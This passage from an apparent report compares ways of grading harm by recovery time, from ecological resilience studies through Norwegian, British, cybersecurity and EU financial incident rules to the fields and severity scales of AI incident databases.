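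The researchers then looked for warning signs in at least 46 identical populations at each dilution over five days. As the tipping point approached, the size of the fluctuations relative to the mean rose more than fourfold. The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals the return time 1/λ, rose from under two days to more than a week. In a separate test, they added salt for one day. Populations at low dilutions recovered, while those at higher dilutions went extinct. Engineering and ecological resilience therefore declined together in this experiment, which is why slow recovery from small shocks is a useful sign of vulnerability to large ones.

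A field test is harder because researchers don't have many identical lakes. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with two lakes. One held mostly small fish and 39 adult largemouth bass, which are predators. The researchers added 12 more bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009 so that bass would gradually dominate the food web. They compared this lake with a neighbouring one where bass already dominated. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, an indicator of algae, every five minutes in summer. In July 2009 the return rate in the altered lake fell close to zero, and the fluctuations were larger than in the other lake for most of that year. The two food webs became similar in August 2010, so the warning came more than a year before the change was complete.

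It is less clear whether the warning came before the point of no return. Carpenter and colleagues write that the signals appeared while the transition was under way, and they did not test whether anybody could still have reversed it. They also had nearly ideal conditions, with slow change, frequent measurements and a second lake to rule out the weather as the cause. Without these, a run of outside shocks can raise the same indicators and cause a false alarm. A real transition can also arrive without warning if something pushes the system across the threshold too fast, or if measurement errors hide the signal. The yeast that died from one day of salt were pushed too fast. Slow recovery could have shown that they were fragile, but it could not have predicted the salt.

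Some theorists had proposed skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, as another warning sign, but it reached high values in the lake and showed no systematic change in the yeast. The evidence for slower recovery is better, since both experiments found it. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says that the intense, continuous monitoring needed to collect enough data may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

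### How long damaged ecosystems take to recover

In *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*, Jones and Schmitz (2009) collected 240 studies of ecosystems after logging, oil spills, farming and other large disturbances. All measured variables recovered in 83 studies, some recovered in 90, and none recovered in 67. Where there was recovery, it took an average of 42 years in forests and typically about 10 years in other ecosystems. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems*, a later review that measured recovery only against comparable reference sites, found similar recovery times.

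These averages are probably too short because they leave out everything that had not recovered. Those recovery times are censored, meaning they are known only to exceed the length of the study. Suppose half of all sites recover in 10 years and half in 60. A 20-year study would report an average of 10 years, although the true average is 35. Jones and Schmitz estimate that 54 per cent of the studies with unrecovered measures had probably not run long enough to tell. Only 5 per cent of all studies showed conclusively that an ecosystem was stuck in an alternative state. Tipping points may therefore explain few of the failures to recover, though they are also hard to prove.

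Nine years later, Jones reached a gloomier conclusion with other colleagues. *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2018) analysed 400 studies and found that ecosystems were improving, at a median rate of 2.9 per cent a year, but rarely recovered completely. Recovery also slowed with time, so early progress is a poor guide to when an ecosystem will fully recover. Ecosystems that had longer to recover were no closer to complete recovery than the others, which suggests that short studies don't fully explain the incomplete recovery. The paper compares rates instead of recovery times because the times don't account for how far each ecosystem had declined.

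Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, measure loss without waiting for recovery to finish. Their "recovery debt" is the cumulative loss relative to a reference level, which they divide by the number of years. Across 348 studies, recovering ecosystems fell short of the reference level by 46 to 51 per cent in number of organisms, 27 to 33 per cent in species diversity, 32 to 42 per cent in carbon cycling and 31 to 41 per cent in nitrogen cycling. The figure for organisms covers an average of 22 years, so the loss is equivalent to having no organisms at all for more than 10 years. It understates the whole harm because it leaves out the damage that a disturbance such as an oil spill or a mine does before it stops.

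Baselines are a weakness in all this work. Only 20 per cent of the studies in the 2009 review had data from before the disturbance, and 58 per cent used undisturbed sites for comparison. Some researchers may have used their own judgement of what recovery looked like. Many sites had probably also been damaged before, in which case "recovery" meant a return to an already poor condition.

### Social and technical systems

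Some researchers apply the same ideas outside ecology. The US Geological Survey's entry *Ecological resilience* (2016) gives the example of a thriving city that falls into a poverty trap. Holling mentions competing technologies, where the one with more users keeps attracting others, so the market can settle on either. Dai and colleagues cite research that found warning signs before a cascading failure of the power grid in western North America in 1996.

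Hysteresis is probably the ecological idea that applies best to AI harm. In the invented benefits case, paying the $2,000 on time would have kept the 200 families in their homes, but repaying it later did not get the homes back. Similarly, cutting phosphorus to its old level would not have cleared Lake Veluwe. The bias from unfinished recoveries also applies, because it is an arithmetic result of stopping observation early, whatever system is being observed.

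The formula is harder to apply outside ecology. It assumes that a system recovers a constant share of its remaining loss in each unit of time, but a company that restores a backup may have no service for five hours and then all of it at once. Estimating λ also requires many small shocks to a system that otherwise stays the same, but engineers change their software after a failure, and people change their plans. Critical slowing down is harder still to measure. The yeast experiment used dozens of identical populations to detect a change of more than threefold. Davidovič's simulations of software incidents showed that an average recovery time can easily move in the wrong direction.

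Ecologists also usually count a population as recovered when its numbers return, even though other fish or trees have replaced the ones that died. By that standard, a city's housing market could recover from a wave of evictions within two years, even though other people would be living in the homes.

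## Rules outside AI that grade harm by recovery time

Some industries outside AI grade harm by recovery time, measured in years for oil spills and hours for bank outages. Oil companies in Norway and chemical sites in Britain estimate recovery times in advance to decide whether an activity is safe enough. Cybersecurity teams and European financial firms grade ongoing or past incidents to decide how to respond and whether to tell a regulator. All of them combine recovery time with at least one other factor, such as how far the damage spreads or how often it may happen.

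### Norwegian oil: recovery time against recurrence

Norwegian rules require every company that drills offshore to set a limit on the environmental risk it will accept. The regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, refers companies to NORSOK Z-013, an industry standard on risk analysis, for guidance on these limits. *Barriers to prevent and limit acute releases to sea*, a review by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, quotes the standard's five categories of damage.

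| Damage | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| Insignificant | Less than 1 month |
| Minor | 1 month to 1 year |
| Moderate | 1 to 3 years |
| Considerable | 3 to 10 years |
| Serious | More than 10 years |

How often each kind of damage may occur comes from MIRA, a method that the consultancy DNV developed for the Norwegian oil industry. Its principle is that damage should be rare compared with the time nature needs to recover from it. The operator chooses p, the largest share of the time that the environment may spend in a damaged state, which is typically 1 or 5 per cent. If recovery takes T years, the highest acceptable frequency is

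f = p / T per year

With a 5 per cent limit, damage that takes one year to heal may occur at most once in 20 years, and damage that takes 10 years at most once in 200 years. With a 1 per cent limit, the intervals are 100 and 1,000 years. The rule treats the environment as either damaged or recovered, so a coast that is nine tenths recovered counts as much against the limit as one covered in oil.

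MIRA includes example limits for a whole region, based on 5 per cent. Dividing 5 per cent by each limit gives the assumed recovery time.

| Recovery time | Highest acceptable frequency | Recovery time assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 year | Once in 20 years | 1 year |
| 1 to 3 years | Once in 59 years | 3 years |
| 3 to 10 years | Once in 200 years | 10 years |
| More than 10 years | Once in 1,000 years | 50 years |

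For recoveries of up to 10 years, the frequency limits are cautious because they assume the longest recovery time in each category. The top category has no maximum, so its limit is based on a chosen figure of 50 years, which is too short for the worst cases. If damage lasts 200 years, the formula allows it once in 4,000 years, but the table allows it once in 1,000. For permanent damage, the formula gives a frequency of zero, so an operator who followed it strictly could not drill if there were any chance of such damage. The table in effect permits a small risk of it.

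The region's operators then share the limit. In the example, the region has two fields with two facilities each, and each facility performs ten operations a year, for a total of 40. For damage that lasts 3 to 10 years, each operation may therefore carry a risk of at most 1 in 8,000. If the estimated risk is higher, the operator must change or abandon the plan. Even below the limit, operators must look for further reductions that are worth their cost, although one large company does so only when the risk exceeds half the limit.

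SINTEF finds several faults in this system. The choice of 5 per cent seems arbitrary. Companies also apply it to each of the four categories separately, so the environment could be damaged for nearly 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴) without anyone breaking a limit. The example's numbers were meant for a region with a particular level of activity, but operators copied them almost unchanged. Recalculating them properly would raise a fairness problem, because a second facility in a region would halve the allowance of the first, even though the first might have been designed to meet the looser limit.

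A more basic criticism is that nobody can estimate recovery times well. An analyst has to estimate how often wells blow out and for how long, where the oil drifts, how many animals it kills and how quickly their populations grow back. Each step adds more assumptions. SINTEF suggests setting limits on earlier steps, such as the frequency of blowouts, which engineers understand and can control. These limits would be easier to check, but a blowout far out at sea would then count the same as one beside a seabird colony.

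The limits also seem to have had little effect on design. The strictest one in the example allows damage lasting more than 10 years in at most 1 operation in 40,000. Blowouts have occurred in about 1 in 3,400 exploration wells, so a company meets the limit as long as fewer than about 1 blowout in 12 causes damage that lasts that long. In one analysis SINTEF looked at, the estimated risk was less than 1 per cent of the limit, so the limit gave the company no reason to change anything. This may be partly because companies set the limits themselves. According to SINTEF, the operators it spoke to wanted the authorities to take a more active role.

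### From recovery time to cumulative loss

The Norwegian industry has since developed a method called ERA Acute, which grades damage by cumulative loss. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Guidance on environmental risk analyses using ERA Acute* (2020) calls this the "resource damage factor". The factor covers the time until the loss reaches its full size, any delay before recovery starts, and the recovery itself. For seabirds, sea mammals and fish, the suggested boundaries between seven grades of damage, from insignificant to extreme, are 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 percent-years.

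The change can reverse the ranking of two spills. Suppose one spill kills 30 per cent of a seabird population that takes 8 years to recover, and another kills 4 per cent of a population that takes 20 years, with both recovering at a steady rate. The first spill is "considerable" and the second is "serious" when graded by recovery time. Under cumulative loss, the first is "major", at 120 percent-years, and the second is "minor", at 40. Most people would probably agree more with the newer ranking.

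ERA Acute also handles uncertainty more openly, because the analyst simulates many spills in different historical weather conditions and reports a probability for each grade of damage instead of a single answer. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association recommends testing how much the results change with the inputs. But simulating the weather does not correct errors in the recovery model, and some of that model's inputs are rough. For example, the standard recovery time for soft seabeds is 20 years, an average taken from a literature search.

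The result also depends heavily on which population the analyst chooses as the baseline, as the guidance warns. A spill that kills 1,500 birds might kill 30 per cent of a local colony of 5,000 but only 1.5 per cent of a national population of 100,000. With a straight-line recovery over 10 years, the loss is 150 percent-years for the colony, which counts as major damage. For the national population it is at most 7.5, which counts as insignificant, even if recovery takes just as long. The guidance therefore recommends that everyone working in the same area use the same boundaries. This makes their results comparable but does not show which boundary is right.

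### British chemical sites: extent and duration

In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) apply to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Operators must assess the risk of a "major accident to the environment", and upper-tier operators must also send regulators a safety report. *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments* explains how to do the assessment. It is a guideline from the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), which brings together companies, trade unions and regulators. The guideline is not compulsory, but *Addressing the Challenges of Applying the CDOIF Guideline for Environmental Risk Tolerability* (Nicholls and Ritchie, 2018) describes it as the regulators' preferred method.

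An assessor gives the worst credible accident two scores from 1 to 4, one for the extent and severity of the damage and one for how long recovery takes. For a river, the damage score depends on the length over which its official chemical or ecological status falls by one class. A length of 2 to 10 km scores 2, up to 200 km scores 3, and anything longer scores 4.

| Duration score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
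|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface water, except drinking water | Under 1 year | 1 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
| Land | Under 3 years | 3 to 20 years | 20 to 50 years | Over 50 years |
| Drinking water sources | None | None | Under 6 years | Over 6 years |

If either score is 1, the event does not count as a major accident to the environment. Otherwise the two scores together give a level from A to D.

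| Extent and severity | Duration 2 | Duration 3 | Duration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | C | D | D |
| 3 | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | B | C |

Each level has two limits on frequency.

| Level | Intolerable if more often than | Broadly acceptable if less often than |
|---|---|---|
| A | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| B | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| C | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1 million years |
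| D | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |

Between the two limits, the operator has to reduce the risk until further reduction would not be reasonably practicable. The COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* sets out how inspectors should judge whether an operator has done enough.

A leak from a chemical works that would damage 15 km of river for 12 years scores 3 for extent and 3 for duration. That makes it level C, so its expected frequency must be no more than once in 10,000 years. If the river would recover in 8 years, the leak would be level B, and the limit would be once in 1,000 years. If the river would recover in 11 months, the leak would not count as a major accident, however much of the river it affected.

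The frequencies apply to the whole site and cover any accident at the given level or worse. If ten tanks each have a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of causing this leak, the total is 1 in 5,000, which is intolerable at level C. Adding up the risks avoids the problem with MIRA, where each category has its own allowance.

Recovery time also affects the British limit more than it affects MIRA's. When recovery from damage to 5 km of river goes from just under 10 years to just over 20, the British limit tightens a hundredfold, from once in 100 years to once in 10,000. MIRA's formula would only halve the acceptable frequency. No formula sets the British steps. *Management of Harm to the Environment* (1998), a report for DETR, the government department then responsible for the environment, built a harm index from severity, size and recovery time. CDOIF derived its tolerable frequencies from this report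 and a 1999 one, and checked them against ten years of data on major accident hazards in the UK.

The duration boundaries came from a working group's discussions, expert judgement and other laws. The six-year boundary for drinking water, for example, reflects the European reporting cycle for water quality. This is convenient for officials, but the boundary doesn't correspond to any particular change in a polluted aquifer.

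Drinking water also produces an odd ranking. An interruption counts as a major accident if it lasts at least two hours and the number of people multiplied by the hours without water exceeds 1,000. Taken literally, the tables put a two-hour interruption for 600 people at level B, because the lowest duration score for drinking water is 3, while damage to 5 km of river that lasts 8 years is only level A. The scoring may reflect a view that harm to people should outweigh harm to fish, which is reasonable, but the duration score then no longer measures duration.

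The guideline requires the assessor to set the level by estimating how long nature would take to recover unaided. An operator cannot lower the level by promising a quick clean-up, and can claim credit for a clean-up only later, when showing that the remaining risk is tolerable. If the water becomes clean before the wildlife returns, the assessor uses the longer time.

Parsons notes in *Lessons Learned from Practical Implementation of CDOIF Environmental Risk Tolerability Guideline* that CDOIF published the guideline in December 2013 and kept it open to feedback from industry. Practical experience led to changes in Version 2, which added duration categories for groundwater so that short-lived pollution of an aquifer nobody drinks from no longer counts as a major accident. For the most hazardous substances, the minimum duration is three months.

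### Cybersecurity: how predictable recovery is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used recoverability differently in Revision 2 of its guide to handling computer security incidents, published in 2012. Responders were to grade an incident by its effect on the organisation's functions, its effect on information, and the effort needed to recover. The guide had four categories of recoverability:

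| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Regular | The organisation can predict the recovery time and has the resources it needs |
| Supplemented | It can predict the recovery time but needs more resources |
| Extended | It can't predict the recovery time and needs outside help |
| Not recoverable | Recovery is impossible, for example because attackers have published stolen data |

None of these categories has a boundary in hours or days. Recovery is "regular" if a company knows that its own staff will need three weeks to rebuild its computers, and "extended" if the company can't tell whether recovery will take two days or two months, even if it ends up taking two days. The categories suit a manager who has to decide in the first few hours whether to call for help. They are less useful for comparing incidents afterwards, because the same attack could be "regular" for a bank and "extended" for a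 village school.

Under NIST's guidance, a worse category did not necessarily mean a more urgent response. NIST advised responders to deal immediately with incidents that were very damaging but easy to fix. When attackers had already published sensitive data, technical staff could do little to reverse it, so NIST suggested passing part of the work to more senior people. Doctors make similar decisions when they treat the patients they can help most instead of those with the worst injuries. Severity and priority scales can therefore rank the same incidents differently, even though both use recoverability.

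NIST replaced the guide in 2025 with Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), which organises the advice around NIST's general framework for managing cybersecurity risk. On the accompanying web page, *Incident Response*, NIST explains that the details of incident response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for a single fixed document. It therefore dropped the detailed handling advice, including the four categories for grading recovery, and directs readers to online resources instead. NIST made this change at a time when, according to the same page, a growing number of damaging incidents had "extended recovery periods".

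The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also includes recoverability in the score that helps it decide which incidents to handle first. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* lists eight categories in the score. Besides recoverability, they cover the effects on functions and information, the attacker's actions, location and identity, how much other sectors depend on the victim, and the potential impact. CISA multiplies each category's score by a weight, adds the results to get a number from 0 to 100, and assigns a priority level.

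With a weighted average, good results in other categories can offset a very bad result in one. If all eight categories had equal weights, an incident from which recovery was impossible but which scored zero on everything else would get 12.5 out of 100. Giving recoverability more weight would raise that score, but recoverability can never add more than its own weight. CISA's actual weights may be quite different. The *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an online version from NCCIC, the centre that developed the score, describes its settings as "notional" and recommends that organisations adapt them. Two organisations can therefore use the same method and get different scores for the same incident.

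### EU finance: hours of disruption

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the software research programme of the same name) requires financial firms to report major computer incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the rules for classifying them. An incident passes the time threshold if it lasts more than 24 hours, or if a computer service that supports a critical or important function is down for more than 2 hours.

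Passing this threshold is not enough to make an incident major. It also has to affect a critical service and pass at least one more threshold from this list:

- The incident affects more than 10 per cent of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10 per cent of a normal day's transactions. (Clients or trading partners that matter especially to the firm or the market can also count.)
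- It harms the firm's reputation, for which a report in the media is enough.
- It has an impact in two or more EU countries.
- It involves a loss of data that harms the firm's business or its ability to meet regulations.
- It costs the firm more than €100,000.

Suppose a bank's payment service, which supports a critical function, is down for three hours. The outage affects 4 per cent of clients, all in one country, and costs the bank €30,000. The incident is not major if nobody complains and no newspaper mentions it, but a newspaper report would make it major, even though the clients would be no worse off. The label "major" is therefore only partly a measure of harm, though this makes some sense for a regulator that wants to know about anything the public is worried about.

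A successful malicious intrusion that may lead to a loss of data counts as major even if it causes no downtime, as when a thief copies a customer database without interrupting the service. The European Commission explains that many of the other criteria could miss intrusions, whose effects may not be known at first.

The timing rules are stricter than many of the measures engineers use. Duration starts when the incident occurs, not when somebody notices it. Downtime ends when service returns to its earlier level or, if there is a backlog, when the firm has cleared it. But if a firm cannot work out when an incident began, it counts from detection, so poor logs may shorten the official duration.

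DORA also requires firms, except very small ones, to treat repeated incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and would together meet the criteria. This rule is the closest DORA comes to the Norwegian concern with frequency, although firms count disruptions after they happen instead of limiting them in advance.

Once an incident counts as major, the firm has to send its regulator an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. A separate act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.10.2024* (2024), sets their content and deadlines. Major incidents aren't graded any further, so an outage of 25 hours and one of 25 days can get the same label. This may not matter much for a rule whose only purpose is to decide who must report.

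### What the schemes add to time

| Scheme | Measure of time | What it adds | What the grade decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | Years until nature recovers | Frequency | Whether an operation can go ahead |
| CDOIF | Years until nature recovers unaided | Extent, severity, frequency | How far a site must reduce its risk |
| NIST Revision 2 | Whether recovery is predictable or possible | Effects on functions and information | How responders set priorities |
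| CISA score | Recoverability, as one of eight categories | The attacker, the victim and the wider effects | The incident's priority level |
| DORA | Hours of duration and downtime | Critical services, clients, money, data, countries, reputation | Whether a firm must report |

Most of these additions cover something that recovery time leaves out. Extent matters because a short stretch of river can take as long to recover as a long one. Criticality matters because two hours without card payments is worse than two hours without a bank's careers page. MIRA and CDOIF also include frequency, which is not part of severity, because they set limits on risk, and a company can reasonably accept a bad outcome if it is rare enough.

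The schemes also differ in how much estimation they require. Under DORA's two-hour threshold, a bank knows after two hours that the downtime is too long, even if the service is still down and the recovery time is therefore censored. The Norwegian and British operators have to estimate recovery time before any spill happens, so they rely on models, whose errors can be large enough to move an accident into another category.

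Even with a perfect model, the grade would depend on the definition of recovery. CDOIF suggests counting an ecosystem as recovered when more than 80 per cent of the damage has healed, because complete recovery is hard to judge. ERA Acute requires a population to reach 99 per cent of its earlier size. Suppose a fish population loses 40 per cent of its numbers and then grows back at a return rate of 0.2 per year, as in the simplest ecological model. It recovers in about 8 years by CDOIF's definition and about 18 by ERA Acute's. These times fall on either side of the 10-year boundary on the British scale for rivers, so the choice of definition alone changes the tolerable frequency by a factor of ten.

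The main gap in these schemes, for harm to people, is that they rarely track the victims' recovery. MIRA and CDOIF at least measure the recovery of whatever the accident damaged. The cybersecurity and finance rules measure the recovery of the organisation that had the incident, which can come well before its victims recover, as with the clinic's bookings. DORA also counts the time taken to clear the backlog, so the downtime includes the wait for a late payment but not the time the customer then needs to recover from the delay.

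## What AI incident databases record about duration and repair

AI incident databases rarely contain the dates needed to work out how long victims took to recover. They describe harm to people as well as faults in systems, but they rely mostly on news reports, which tend to cover the damage and not the recovery.

### From news report to record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. The total has since grown to about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

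*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools 1,901 incidents from several databases, follows the AIID in counting one continuous episode as one incident, however long it lasts. Later lawsuits, fines and recalls belong to the same incident, so a record can include news of a repair years afterwards if somebody submits it. But the study matches records using a language model instructed to keep them apart when a match is uncertain, so a follow-up story could end up as a separate incident.

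The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is more automated, crawling the web for media reports and classifying them, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains. It is also much larger. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 7,027 entries from the monitor, 1,200 from the AIID and 1,478 from AIAAIC, a third repository that covers AI, algorithms and automation.

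Outside researchers add fields, which they call taxonomies, to the AIID's records. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University produced the first of these. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a newer project, uses a language model to classify the same incidents.

### Fields for dates, remedies and recovery

CSET's first taxonomy came closest to recording duration. Its page in the AI Incident Database, *CSETv0*, lists a beginning date, an ending date and a total financial cost. The ending date is when the incident ended, not when anyone recovered. For the invented benefits agency, it would probably be the day the agency switched off its fraud detector.

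That taxonomy's severity scale mentions repair only at the lowest level, where harm is "easily remedied". The scale also grades near misses, which have no recovery time to measure. Of the 100 incidents on the page, annotators marked 41 as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET applied its second taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents, then stopped. Paeth and colleagues say the taxonomy records details such as dates, but the fields in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, such as the sector and the system's autonomy, include no ending date, remedy or recovery. CSET also deferred the severity of harm to a future version of the taxonomy's underlying framework.

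The table below compares the fields on those two pages with the fields recorded by the OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker. Popchanovska and colleagues list the fields for the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* lists them for the MIT tracker.

| Schema | Start | End | Remedy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first taxonomy | Beginning date | Ending date of the incident | Only as "easily remedied" | Not listed |
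| CSET, second taxonomy | Date | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| MIT tracker | Year | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| OECD monitor | Not listed | Not listed | Mitigation actions | Not listed |
| AIAAIC | Time of occurrence | Not listed | Responses | Not listed |

A field for responses is useful, but it shows what somebody did or promised, not whether the victims recovered. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract responses from one article per entry. The model found at least one response in 6,902 of 9,705 entries. Their labels include "Incident Response and Recovery" and another for compensation. They did not check whether anyone had carried out the reported actions or whether the actions had worked. For the other 2,803 entries the model returned "No mitigation taken", which means only that it found no response in the article. That article was the first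 one linked to the incident, so it was probably the least likely to describe a repair.

Cybersecurity has a slightly better template. CISA published a list of 16 data categories for cyber incidents, including a timeline with the dates of detection and "effective control". An analyst could use these dates to calculate the time from detection to containment, but not the detection delay or the time to recovery.

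### The MIT severity scale

The MIT tracker grades each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for several types of harm. The types come from CSET, and the tracker's developers added measurable thresholds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the scale for a survey of AI experts. This is a shortened version of the one they used:

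| Type of harm | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Substantial | 4 Severe | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Minor injuries at most | Severe injuries, no deaths | 1 to 99 casualties | Up to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths |
| Infrastructure | Brief local disruption at most | City-wide power cut | Several towns lose services | Nationwide internet blackout | Several countries lose power |
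| Property | Under $10,000 | Up to $1 million | Up to $100 million | Up to $10 billion | Over $100 billion |
| Financial | Under $10,000 | Up to $1 million | Up to $100 million | Up to $10 billion | Over $100 billion |
| Environmental | Minor, reversible damage at most | Mostly or partly reversible damage | Long-term or ecosystem-level damage | Ecosystem collapse, irreversible habitat damage | Continental or global devastation |
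| Toxic content | Moderately offensive | Hate speech or falsehoods affecting thousands | Harassment or incitement affecting thousands | Mass radicalisation | Breakdown of society or of shared truth |
| Differential treatment | Noticeable bias at most | Clear or systemic discrimination | Institutionalised discrimination | Apartheid-like conditions | Global oppression |
| Civil rights | Minor inconvenience at most | Severe restrictions on thousands | Widespread violations affecting thousands | Near-total suppression, up to millions affected | Rights abolished across continents |
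| Democratic norms | Slight irregularities at most | Election interference | Systematic voter suppression | Authoritarian takeover | Global collapse or "authoritarian lock-in" |
| Privacy | Contained breach of basic data at most | Up to 1,000 people | Up to 1 million people | Over 1 million people | Global loss of privacy |

Only the environmental row grades reversibility. The scale's only references to duration are "long-term" damage in that row, "brief" at the bottom of the infrastructure row, and "lock-in" at the top of the democratic norms row. All the other levels depend on the number of people or dollars, the area affected, or the kind of harm.

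As a result, a nationwide internet blackout scores 4 whether it lasts ten minutes or a month. A broken arm and a permanent spinal injury can both score 2. A leak of 50,000 people's passwords scores 3, and so does a leak of their medical histories, although people can change a password in a minute but can't make a medical history secret again.

Only the row for direct environmental damage grades reversibility, and it rarely matters. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page notes that only one incident in the tracker had scored above 1 in that row.

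Saeri and colleagues point out other weaknesses. People who tested the survey thought $10 billion was too low for a catastrophe, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, which left a loss of $50 billion without a level. They also doubt that a given level is equally bad for every type of harm, since authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Recovery time would at least use the same unit for all of them, though equal times would not mean equal harm.

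The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The current edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the scale rates single incidents and so misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

### How far raters agree

A language model produces the tracker's ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original two-step method. The model first read the reports, summarised the incident and listed the harms. It then rated their severity from that structured list alone, because commentary in the reports had led to mistakes. This probably made the ratings more consistent, but the model could not take into account how long a harm lasted if the list left that out.

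Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off. Disagreement was more common for qualitative harms than for those with numerical thresholds. On the scale for financial loss, each level covers losses up to 100 times larger than the one below, so even a one-point error can be serious.

Evidence on the current system is mixed. The *Harm Taxonomy* page reports that the model agrees with the human expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. *How is AI harming us?* still describes a systematic validation study as unfinished.

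Matching human experts may also be a low standard, because the experts disagree with each other. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and tests agreement between coders on 150 of them. Before the coders discussed their differences, agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed and on which cases were the worst. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement among CSET's annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds.

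The source material makes recovery harder to code consistently. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* contrasts security advisories, which read like engineering documents, with AIAAIC's records, which read like journalism, and treats its counts of the latter as less reliable. Coders would probably agree on a recovery date that an article states, but would agree less often on whether somebody had recovered at all.

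### Two measures built from the records

Two studies by overlapping teams try to get more out of these databases with statistics borrowed from research on inequality. The first, *AI Harmonics*, uses 816 annotations of AIAAIC incidents. It ranks groups of victims by how serious it is to harm them and then calculates an index, AIH, for each type of harm. The paper defines AIH as the area under a curve, but the formula simplifies to

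AIH = (average rank − ½) / number of ranks

In the example ranking, artists are at 1, users at 6, vulnerable groups at 7 and the general public at 9. Political and economic harm has the highest index, 0.85 (an average rank of about 8.2), and financial and business harm has the lowest, 0.51 (about 5.1).

The index therefore measures only who the victims were, so a user who loses an hour's work and a user who loses a career both count as 6. The annotations could not have shown the difference in duration, because the only time they record is when the annotator made them. The ranking of groups is only an illustration, and anyone applying the method can choose their own. Swapping a few neighbouring groups hardly changes the order of the harms, but across all possible rankings the index for physical harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86.

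*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* applies the same index to the MIT tracker's severity ratings for 1,498 incidents. These ratings are closer to what most people mean by severity. Each incident is rated on ten types of harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. Ratings from 0 to 5 make six ranks, so a type of harm rated 1 in every incident would have an index of exactly 0.25. Direct environmental harm has an index of 0.2499. Malicious content has the highest direct index, 0.3588, which still corresponds to an average rating of only about 1.7.

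The paper then combines the three kinds of rating using a Lorenz zonoid, a multidimensional version of the curve that economists use to show income inequality. The related Gini indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the five severity levels. Environmental harm ranks first on these indices and malicious content ranks last.

This near reversal occurs because the indices are high when incidents cluster at any one level, including the lowest. If every incident scored 1 on all three ratings, the distance-based index would be about 0.462, and the figure for environmental harm is 0.461. Environmental harm ranks first because nearly all of its ratings are "negligible". The paper warns that a high value does not mean greater severity, but still suggests that the top categories may deserve a closer look when setting priorities. The indices seem a poor guide for that purpose, and they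 cannot take duration into account because the year is the only time field the paper lists in the data.

### Why the end of a harm seldom reaches a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through before a database records it. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the harm has to fit the database's definition of an incident. These filters are likely to let through sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English speakers and to screen out slow harm to poor or remote communities.

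Small differences at each filter compound into a large one. If sudden harms have an 80 per cent chance of passing each of six filters, 26 per cent of them reach the database. If slow harms have a 50 per cent chance, only 1.6 per cent do. These percentages are invented, but they show how a database could contain 17 times as large a share of sudden harms as of slow ones. Recovery times from such a database might well be too short, although the press also prefers the worst cases, which would lengthen them.

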